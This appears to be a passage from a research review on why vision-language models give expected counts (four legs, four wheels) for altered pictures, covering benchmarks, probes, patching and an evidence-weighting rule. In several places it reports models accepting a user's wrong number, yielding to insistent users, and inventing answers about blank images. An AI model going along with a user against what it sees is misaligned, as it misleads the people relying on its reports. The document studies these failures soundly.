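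On the yes-or-no questions, the models were right for every unaltered picture but for only 25.11% of the altered ones. The right answer was always yes for the unaltered pictures and always no for the altered ones. Some of the errors could therefore come from a general tendency to answer yes, like the one older models showed on ordinary pictures.

People make the same mistake when they have very little time. In a small study with the animal pictures, people who saw a picture for 0.2 seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number about a third of the time. With two seconds, they were right 93.75% of the time.

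### What makes the usual answer more or less likely

Vo and colleagues repeated the two neutral questions with several changes to the picture or the prompt.

| Change | Average accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.05% | |
| Subject's name added at the top of the image | 12.56% | −4.49 |
| Instruction to rely only on what is visible | 18.92% | +1.87 |
| Request to double-check the first answer | 19.75% | +2.70 |
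| Background removed | 38.14% | +21.09 |

Adding a name such as "Adidas" to the image doesn't give the model a number, but it probably makes the usual number easier to recall. Putting the name in the question had a similar effect on the two models tested, lowering accuracy by 4.75 points on average. The largest drop was in o4-mini's accuracy on chess pieces, which fell from 44% to 16%. On animal legs, accuracy was already too close to zero to fall much.

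Removing the background helped far more than asking the model to look again. For animals, the researchers cropped the pictures to the lower half with the legs, which removed most of the body too. This made the animal harder to recognise but may also have made the legs easier to count.

The usual answer became 41 percentage points less common, but right answers rose by only 21 points, so the share of other wrong answers must have grown from about 7% to 27%. When the models stopped giving the usual number, they often miscounted.

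Models that mark each object before counting did much better on the animals. Moondream-2B, a small open model, has a counting mode that outputs a position for every object it finds. The researchers counted these positions and got the right number for 74% of the altered animals. Telling the five larger models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the advantage seems to come from training a model to point rather than asking it to work step by step.

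### CounterCount and the pattern of errors

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test with 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The pictures in each pair differ in one detail, such as a car with six wheels instead of four or a cat with three legs. Most of the counts are small enough that a model should not lose track.

The researchers tested 16 models, 14 of them open, on multiple-choice questions. Each question had four numbers as options, including the true count and the usual one. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Accuracy was almost the same when the models wrote their own number, at 90.9% and 46.8%, so the options didn't cause the drop.

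People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures are based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. The participants had also first passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they had some warning that the models didn't get. The gap between people and models is still far too large for this to explain all of it.

High accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't show that a model can count, because the model can recognise a cat and recall that cats have four legs. Errors on altered pictures are more informative. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of these pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of the errors. If the models had picked at random among the three wrong options whenever they missed the right answer, that share would have been about 33%.

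The models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed and 22% to 36% of pictures with a part added. No simple tendency to count too high or too low fits both results. A poor counter might give the usual number by accident, since it is often close to the true one. For example, a model that tends to undercount would say "four" for a dog with five legs, but it would also say "two" for a dog with three, instead of the usual four.

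The rate may be higher for missing parts simply because a model could assume they are hidden. If a photograph shows a dog with three visible legs, the model could answer four because the question asks how many legs the dog has, not how many are visible. However, people rarely read the pictures that way.

The concentration of errors shows that expectation usually determines which wrong number a model gives. It doesn't show that the model would otherwise have counted correctly, because a model that counts unreliably could default to the usual number. Accuracy on altered pictures fell as the count rose, from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more, which suggests that counting difficulty also contributes.

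### Whether the models could have counted correctly

A better test is to weaken the expectation and see whether models then answer correctly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by showing models 16 worked examples before the question. The examples were pictures of other animals, some ordinary and some altered, with their leg counts.

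| Model | Change on altered animals | Change on ordinary animals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +32.6 points | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | +29.4 points | −6.3 points |

The examples didn't change the models' weights, so the models must already have had much of the ability they needed. A model that starts counting legs instead of recalling the number will sometimes miscount, which would explain the small loss on ordinary animals. Smaller models in the same family gained much less, about 11 points with 4 billion parameters and 9 with 8 billion.

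Vo and colleagues had less success with only two examples, one animal with four legs and one with five. These raised o4-mini's accuracy on altered animals from 0.2% to 1.8% and GPT-4.1's from 9.5% to 25.3%. When the researchers also told the models that the examples had been verified and that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.8%. That figure is hard to interpret, because the model had just seen a five-legged animal and could have guessed "five" without counting. With the same hint, o4-mini accepted that the animal was unusual and gave the usual number only 13% of the time, but it was right just 8% of the time.

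Information about the count may be lost after the vision encoder. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, and the classifier could tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones 95% of the time. The full model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. But the full model could also tell four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, so the expectation of four legs wasn't its only problem.

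Training on the task helps somewhat. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two Qwen2.5-VL models got none of the VLMBias animals right at first, but 22% to 35% after training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals with various numbers of legs. The improvement didn't reliably extend to the other subjects in VLMBias.

### Does it matter if the question names the expected number?

In CounterCount, the expectation seems to come from the picture. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal", accuracy hardly changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by about 4 points, perhaps because the animal became harder to recognise. These results concern the name of the subject, not a number in the question.

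The yes-or-no questions in VLMBias name the usual count or version. The models wrongly accepted it about 75% of the time, almost exactly as often as they gave the usual answer to the neutral questions. Naming the expected number may therefore add little, at least for pictures where the models already answer from memory. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of question differ in form, and the usual answer was already so common for animal legs that any further increase would have been hard to detect.

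*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to combining the two sources, with prompts that stated what is usually true before asking about an altered picture. Across eight models, accuracy on counting questions was 83.1% for ordinary pictures and 17.0% for altered ones. For the altered pictures, 77.9% of answers gave the usual number. GPT-5 answered correctly for 15.1% of the altered pictures and Claude Sonnet 4 for 19.5%, both with extended reasoning off or at its minimum.

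These scores are very low, but Sun and colleagues don't report results without the reminder, so it is unclear how much the reminder contributed. They also didn't name an unexpected wrong number. Showing an enlarged view of the relevant part of the image slightly lowered average accuracy on the counting questions.

Some evidence suggests that a wrong number can mislead models even when it isn't the number people would expect. In the waterlily study's colour experiment, the models usually accepted "the purple banana" when the picture showed a yellow one, although ordinary knowledge also contradicted the prompt. It is unknown whether they would accept "the dog's six legs" as easily.

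There appears to be no published test that crosses expected and unexpected wrong counts in the question. It would need pictures of five-legged dogs and of five similar objects with no usual number, such as flowers. For each picture, the researchers would ask whether there are four and whether there are six. Both numbers are wrong by one, but only "four legs" is expected. The extra pull of the expected number would be:

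(yes to four legs − yes to six legs) − (yes to four flowers − yes to six flowers)

Subtracting the flower results removes any general preference for the lower number. It also removes any general tendency to say yes, unless that tendency is so strong that the model accepts nearly everything. Adding a neutral "how many?" question would show how often the model answers "four" from memory when the question doesn't suggest it. The result would probably depend on how strong the expectation is, which *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) measures in its study of when models follow what an image shows.

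### How newer models perform

Vo and colleagues later added two models from the second half of 2025. GPT-5 scored 30.72% on VLMBias and Grok 4 scored 17.71%. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from chess pieces, where it was right 84.72% of the time. It scored 4.76% on animal legs, so a model can improve on average and still be misled by some expectations.

The newest results on pictures of this kind come from CounterCount, which tested 16 models, including some released in mid-2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures than both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

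Poor counting alone can't easily explain Sonnet 5's result. In the dot test by Jia and colleagues, it reliably counted up to 20 dots, and most of the altered pictures show far fewer parts than that. The tests aren't fully comparable, because an animal's parts are harder to separate than dots, and because Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off. When they turned it on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points, but they didn't try this with Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

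Warning the 16 models that some images were altered and that counts might be unrealistic raised their average score from 49.5% to 53.8%. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models appear to have no published scores on either benchmark.

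## What changing answers show about a model's belief in its count

If a model counts three flowers but describes four when told to, it may believe there are three and contradict that belief in its description. Or it may have no settled belief about the number, so its answer depends on the prompt.

### What it would mean to believe a count

A reasonable test is whether the model keeps answering "three" when irrelevant wording changes, and changes its answer when the number of flowers changes. The second condition matters because a model that answered "four" about every picture would keep its answer whatever wrong number the question contained. The models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested often said a cat had the usual four legs when the picture showed three, and such an answer can be very stable without reflecting the picture.

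*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) applied similar tests to text-only models. On one set of factual questions, a model gave the same answer to two paraphrases 69.5% of the time, and on another set only 25.8% of the time. A model also correctly judged 85.6% of the facts that followed from a given statement. When it rejected such a fact, logic required it to reject the original statement too, but it did so only 16.5% of the time. The paper notes that a stricter standard for belief is possible and treats being belief-like as a matter of degree. That suits counting, since a model may keep answering "two" for one picture but easily change its answer of "nine" for another.

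A stable answer can also be wrong. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes truth as the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a false belief is defective but still a belief. A model that answers "four" when shown three flowers, however the question is worded, and that tracks the picture in other ways, has a false belief.

A count offered by the user is sometimes relevant, though. A user who says there are four flowers may have looked at them, so a model that gives three and four similar probabilities could reasonably treat the statement as evidence. It should still give more weight to a plausible number than to an absurd one. The "five" in "This is photo number five" is unrelated to the flowers and should have no effect.

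### Three explanations for a swayed answer

Suppose a model correctly counts six cups in a picture, but then a new prompt mentions a different number and the model repeats it. The table gives three explanations for the changed answer and what each predicts when the number in the prompt rises from seven to twelve.

| Explanation | Effect of moving from seven to twelve | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
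| The count was uncertain | The model accepts seven more often than twelve. | It accepts a wider range of numbers when the picture is blurred or crowded. |
| The model knows the count but goes along | The distance matters little, except perhaps for absurd numbers. | The user's tone and apparent wishes matter, and a neutral question brings back "six". |
| The model copies the number | The distance makes no difference. | The model also repeats numbers that the prompt only mentions or denies. |

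The waterlily study's results fit different explanations depending on how many objects were in the picture. With two to four objects, the models mainly followed numbers that were one too high, as the uncertainty explanation predicts. With more objects, the distance between the wrong number and the true count made almost no difference, which fits the other two explanations better.

We can't tell from a flat response whether a model is going along with the user or copying the number. Disabling a few attention heads stopped most of the repetition, which suggests copying, but a model that went along with the user would also need some way to get the number into its answer. Tone is more informative because copying shouldn't depend on how politely a user objects. In the tests of insistent users, the wording of the objection often changed how many models gave way, so copying can't fully explain those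 results.

A correct answer to the baseline question, "how many?", shows only that the model can produce the count when a prompt asks for it. When told to describe seven cups, the model may never work out the count, in which case it has no correct count to hide.

Averages over many pictures can also mislead. If a model copies every offered number for half the pictures and none for the other half, its average copying rate is 50%, even though it behaves consistently on each picture. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of the offered number separately for each picture.

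### Measuring the spread for one picture

One way to test a model's belief in its count is to ask about the same picture many times, suggesting different counts in the question. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers will differ even when the prompt stays the same. The calculation has to remove that variation to isolate the effect of the suggested counts.

Here is an example with invented figures. A picture shows six cups, and the experimenter collects ten answers for each of four offered counts.

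| Offered count | Answers of "six" out of ten | True-count match |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.8 |

The average match is 0.5. The calculation then has three steps:

1. **Variance between the offered counts:** (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3²) ÷ 3 = 0.0667.
2. **Variance expected from chance:** for each match rate *p*, calculate *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 9. The average of the four results is 0.0222.
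3. **Variance due to the number:** 0.0667 − 0.0222 = 0.044.

The divisors are 3 and 9, one less than the number of offered counts (4) and the number of answers (10), because the experimenter estimates the averages from the same data. The square root of 0.044 is 0.21, so changing the number typically moves the match rate about 21 percentage points from its average. If the result of the third step is zero or negative, the experiment has found no effect of the number.

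Ten answers per number is a small sample. Even if the number in the question had no effect, chance would produce differences this large about one time in twenty. An experimenter would need more answers to draw conclusions about a single picture, but could manage with ten when averaging over hundreds of pictures.

The variance also does not depend on the order of the match rates. In this example, the match rate rises steadily as the offered count moves away from six, which suggests that the model is uncertain of its count. If the same four rates appeared in a random order, the variance would still be 0.044, but uncertainty would no longer explain the pattern.

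A more serious problem is that a model gets a perfect score if it always copies the offered count. It never answers "six", so its true-count match is 0 for every offered count and the variance is 0. The average answer is also a poor measure. If every wrong answer in the example repeats the offered count, the averages are 6.8, 7.2, 7.2 and 7.2, which look almost stable.

Comparing pairs of answers avoids both problems. The method measures how often two answers differ when the offered counts were different, and how often they differ when the offered count was the same. In this example, if wrong answers always repeat the offered count, those rates are 76.7% and 44.4%. The gap of 32 points is the effect of the offered number. It would be 100 points for a model that always copied the number and about 0 for one that the number didn't affect.

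### Whether the right count is still inside the model

The evidence that a model counts correctly but follows the wrong number in the question would be stronger if researchers could find the right count inside the model while it gave a wrong answer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) looked for the right count with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Their prompts contained no misleading number, so the study is about ordinary counting errors.

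They tested two sizes of InternVL2 and two of Qwen3-VL, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of pictures. In four sets, each picture showed one to nine circles, squares or triangles on a white background. The fifth was CountBench, limited to nine objects. They trained separate probes on the internal state at the last position of the prompt to predict the true count, the model's answer, and whether that answer was wrong.

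Most types of probe for the true count scored above 80% on the drawn shapes, and they were nearly perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. These scores include pictures that the model counted correctly, but they still imply that a probe could often recover the right count when the model answered wrongly. For example, InternVL2-4B answered only about 39% of these pictures correctly, so a probe with 80% accuracy must have been right on at least two thirds of the pictures that the model got wrong.

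Probes could first detect the true count in fairly early layers, while the model's own answer was clearest near the end. The probes for the true count also relied on different patterns of activity from the probes for the model's answer, which El-Shangiti and colleagues interpret as a mismatch between the internal count and the stated one. Even two probes trained separately on the same labels could rely on somewhat different patterns, so measuring that difference would help to show how large the mismatch is.

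The result is harder to interpret because the drawn shapes all had a fixed size. More objects meant more coloured area, so a probe could have used the area instead of a count. A further test on the vision encoder had a similar problem. The researchers concluded that the error detector had probably learned to recognise crowded scenes, where the model makes more mistakes.

To test whether the patterns affect the answer, researchers changed the internal state of InternVL2-1B, moving it away from the pattern for the model's wrong count and towards the pattern for the right one. Accuracy on one set of pictures rose from about 27% to 46%, while a change in a random direction didn't help. The pattern can therefore influence the answer, but the researchers used the right count to choose the direction, so the result doesn't show that the model had a usable count of its own.

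### Asking again when a probe detects an error

El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried using the probes to improve the models' answers. When a probe predicted that an answer was wrong, they repeated the question with the model's previous answer and added "That's definitely wrong." The largest gain was 15.6 percentage points, for InternVL2-4B on shapes of mixed colours and types, and the average gain was 5.3 points. The table gives the results for those shapes and for CountBench.

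| Model and pictures | First answers | Every question repeated | Only flagged questions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B, mixed shapes | 34.62% | 50.85% | 50.21% |
| InternVL2-1B, mixed shapes | 26.50% | 23.50% | 31.80% |
| InternVL2-1B, CountBench | 40.15% | 49.24% | 46.97% |
| InternVL2-4B, CountBench | 51.33% | 54.73% | 55.11% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, CountBench | 72.92% | 78.79% | 79.31% |
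| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.92% | 89.02% | 88.59% |

The probe wasn't responsible for the largest gain, since repeating every question did slightly better. Repeating every question also beat or tied with the probe in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and picture set. The probe made it unnecessary to ask everything twice, and it mattered most for InternVL2-1B, which often got worse when the researchers challenged all its answers.

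These second answers are also a small test of a model's belief in its count. On the drawn shapes, the probe sometimes flagged a right answer by mistake, and the model was told that its answer was definitely wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B still kept its count at least 83% of the time, and InternVL2-4B did so 62% to 84% of the time, depending on the pictures and the type of probe. This challenge was milder than a user's insistence on four, because it didn't suggest another number.

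When the probe correctly flagged an error, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right count 25% to 61% of the time and InternVL2-4B only 9% to 28%. So InternVL2-4B usually couldn't give the right count even when told that its answer was wrong, although a probe could read that count in most such cases. It seems an overstatement to say that the model knew the count and merely failed to say it.

### What a probe doesn't prove

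A probe shows that a trained classifier can extract information from a model's internal activity, but the model itself may not use that information. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) tested three models on questions about whether an object is present. In 68% to 91% of the models' errors, Zhang could read the right answer from the middle layers. But when Zhang replaced the activity of whole layers with activity from another run, a technique called patching, he found no meaningful changes in the answers.

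Other patching experiments do change answers. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) replaced the activity at every position, and most of the effect came from the positions that hold the image. This could push a model away from the answer supported by the picture, but never towards it. *Believing Is Seeing* found a similar imbalance. Strengthening the attention heads that carry the picture's answer corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases in which the model had answered from expectation. Losing visual information inside a model therefore seems easier than restoring its influence.

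A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the model may encode the information in a form the probe can't detect. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) allows for this by calculating upper and lower limits on the share of errors in which a model had the visual evidence but didn't use it. The paper covers colours, materials and shapes rather than counts.

The clearest case of a model registering one thing and answering another involves black images. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models 1,000 questions, 150 of them about counts, and replaced each picture with a black one. A probe distinguished the black pictures from the real ones at least 99% of the time in every model. In 28.1% of cases, which Hong and Quan call "split beliefs", the models registered the change and their output depended on the picture, but they still gave a made-up answer.

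The researchers conclude only that a failure to detect the blank picture can't explain the answers models gave about it. Their probe doesn't show that a model used the information it registered. Detecting that a picture is entirely black is also much easier than recognizing that it shows six cups. Behaviour varied widely between models. The two Qwen3-VL models declined to answer, or said that the picture was blank, in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%.

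### High confidence in wrong counts

The uncertainty explanation needs a measure of how sure a model is, usually the probability the model gives its answer. This probability can be very high even when the count is wrong. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report that LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B often give a wrong number a probability above 90%. In their example, a picture shows three baseball players and the model answers "Four" with a probability of 92%. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same case and identifies the model as LLaVA.

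Neither paper reports how often this happens, so much of the argument depends on one example. The researchers also take the three separate clusters in the model's attention as a sign that it had correctly identified three players. This is weak evidence because, across the whole study, the number of clusters was almost unrelated to whether an answer was right.

They suggest repeating the question as a better check, since the model would then switch between "four" and "three". This is puzzling because, when they drew ten answers from each model, they kept only the most likely words, up to a combined probability of 90%. A "four" with a probability of 92% would be the only word kept, so the model should say "four" every time. It could switch only if earlier words in the answer changed and altered the probability of the number.

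Agreement between repeated answers was still a useful guide to correctness on average. When all ten answers to a question agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. On questions about whether objects were present, agreement predicted correctness fairly well for all three models, while the probability of a single answer predicted it little better than chance. But on a more general set of questions, that probability was a good predictor for PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

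High confidence in a wrong count doesn't contradict the uncertainty explanation, but it means that a low probability isn't the only warning sign and that a high one may not reflect good visual evidence. This could be one reason the baseline probability predicted so little about which wrong numbers models accepted in the waterlily study.

### Weighing the text against the picture

Uncertainty can also be part of a more precise account, in which a model adds up evidence from the text and the picture. Barua and colleagues propose this rule for a text and an image that support different answers:

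Log-odds of the text's answer = βT·eT + βV·eV + prior

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of one probability divided by another, here the text's answer over the picture's answer. Zero means that the model favours neither, and a positive value means that it favours the text's answer. The terms on the right are:

- **eT, the evidence from the text:** how far the text alone moves the model towards the text's answer, compared with the question alone.
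- **eV, the evidence from the picture:** the same measurement with only the picture. It is normally negative, because the picture supports the other answer.
- **βT and βV, the weights:** how strongly each kind of evidence counts when the model has both.
- **The prior:** the model's preference between the two answers when it has only the question.

The researchers used 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and real-world scenes, and measured the evidence and the prior for each example. They varied the evidence by blurring the pictures and replacing words in the texts. For each model and dataset, they estimated one pair of weights from cases with at most one source degraded, then used those weights to predict the answers to new questions with both sources degraded.

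The predictions accounted for 69% of the variation (R²) in Gemma3-4B's preferences and 80% to 86% for the other three models. A rule under which the model follows whichever source it is more confident in accounted for only 45% to 61%. The same weights also worked when the researchers hid parts of the picture and made the text vaguer. Among the cases with a consistent choice, 75% to 82% of the choices that models made after reasoning matched the preferences measured this way.

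The rule explains how a model can follow the text even though it gives the picture more weight. On the everyday photographs, Qwen3.5-4B gave text a weight of about 0.43 and pictures about 0.76. But the evidence averaged 6.1 from undamaged text and −3.0 from undamaged pictures. The weighted total slightly favours the text, mainly because a sentence can give the answer directly, while the model has to work out what a picture shows.

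### A near and a far wrong count

To apply the rule to counting, suppose a picture shows six cups and a caption gives a wrong number. The weights below are those of Qwen3.5-4B, but the evidence and priors are invented. The picture is only slightly stronger evidence for six than for seven, but much stronger evidence for six than for twelve.

| | Caption says seven | Caption says twelve |
|---|---|---|
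| Text | 0.43 × 6 = 2.58 | 0.43 × 6 = 2.58 |
| Picture | 0.76 × −1.5 = −1.14 | 0.76 × −8 = −6.08 |
| Prior | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total log-odds | 1.44 | −4.00 |
| Probability of the caption's number, compared with six | 81% | 2% |

The model in this example usually accepts seven and almost never accepts twelve, although the captions are equally clear and the weights are the same. The uncertainty explanation predicts this pattern, and the models in the waterlily study behaved similarly with small groups.

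The flat response above four objects is much harder to fit with this rule. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* describes models that repeated a prompt's claim of fifty-nine cats when the picture showed nine. Suppose a model shown the cats gives "nine" a probability of 50% and "fifty-nine" only 0.001%. With no prior preference between the two, the picture's evidence for "fifty-nine" over "nine" is then −10.8. With the same weights and text evidence as before, the rule gives "fifty-nine" a probability of about 0.4%, but the models usually repeated such numbers.

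For the repetition rate to stay at 80% to 90%, the evidence from the picture would have to stay between about −1.6 and −0.5, whether the prompt mentioned ten cats or fifty-nine. That seems implausible for a model that has just answered "nine". The evidence from the text could instead grow with the size of the error, but there is no obvious reason why it should.

This doesn't refute the rule for the cases that Barua and colleagues studied. They report no separate results for counting, and their texts made claims about the scene, whereas "Describe the 59 cats in the image" is an instruction. An instruction may influence the answer directly, without acting as evidence about the picture. Copying the number from the prompt would also affect the answer this way, so a response that doesn't vary with distance suggests that the model is doing something other than weighing evidence.

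### How little clarity and expectation predict

*Believing Is Seeing* tested a related rule on conflicts between a picture and a model's expectations. In one picture, an eagle sits on a pirate's shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. The rule uses two cues, how clear the picture is and how strong the expectation is. The researchers varied clarity by adding blur or noise, and measured the strength of the expectation by asking the model without a picture.

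Both cues had the predicted effect in ten of eleven open models, and their effects were additive. In the seven tests that set the blur at a fixed picture size, the strongest blur reduced the share of answers that followed the picture by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the expectation was weak or strong. Clearer pictures also helped GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so the effect of clarity isn't limited to small open models.

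Yet together the two cues explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between items. They also predicted individual decisions poorly. Given one case in which the answer followed the picture and one in which it followed the expectation, the rule ranked them correctly 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures look very different from the 69% to 86% that Barua and colleagues report, but the two studies measured different things. Barua and colleagues measured how each picture changed the model's preference when there was no text. The clarity measure in *Believing Is Seeing* depends only on the amount of blur or noise, so it treats an obvious eagle and a barely visible one as equally clear if both pictures have the same blur or noise. *Believing Is Seeing* also predicted which answer won, which is harder than predicting a score approximately.

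For counting, this suggests that general properties such as blur or the number of objects may predict an average tendency well but individual answers badly. Two pictures of six cups can differ greatly in how strongly they support "six" over "seven". The baseline probability in the waterlily study was specific to each picture and still predicted little. But it was a single probability, and the rule Barua and colleagues propose would require knowing how strongly the picture supports the true count over each number offered.
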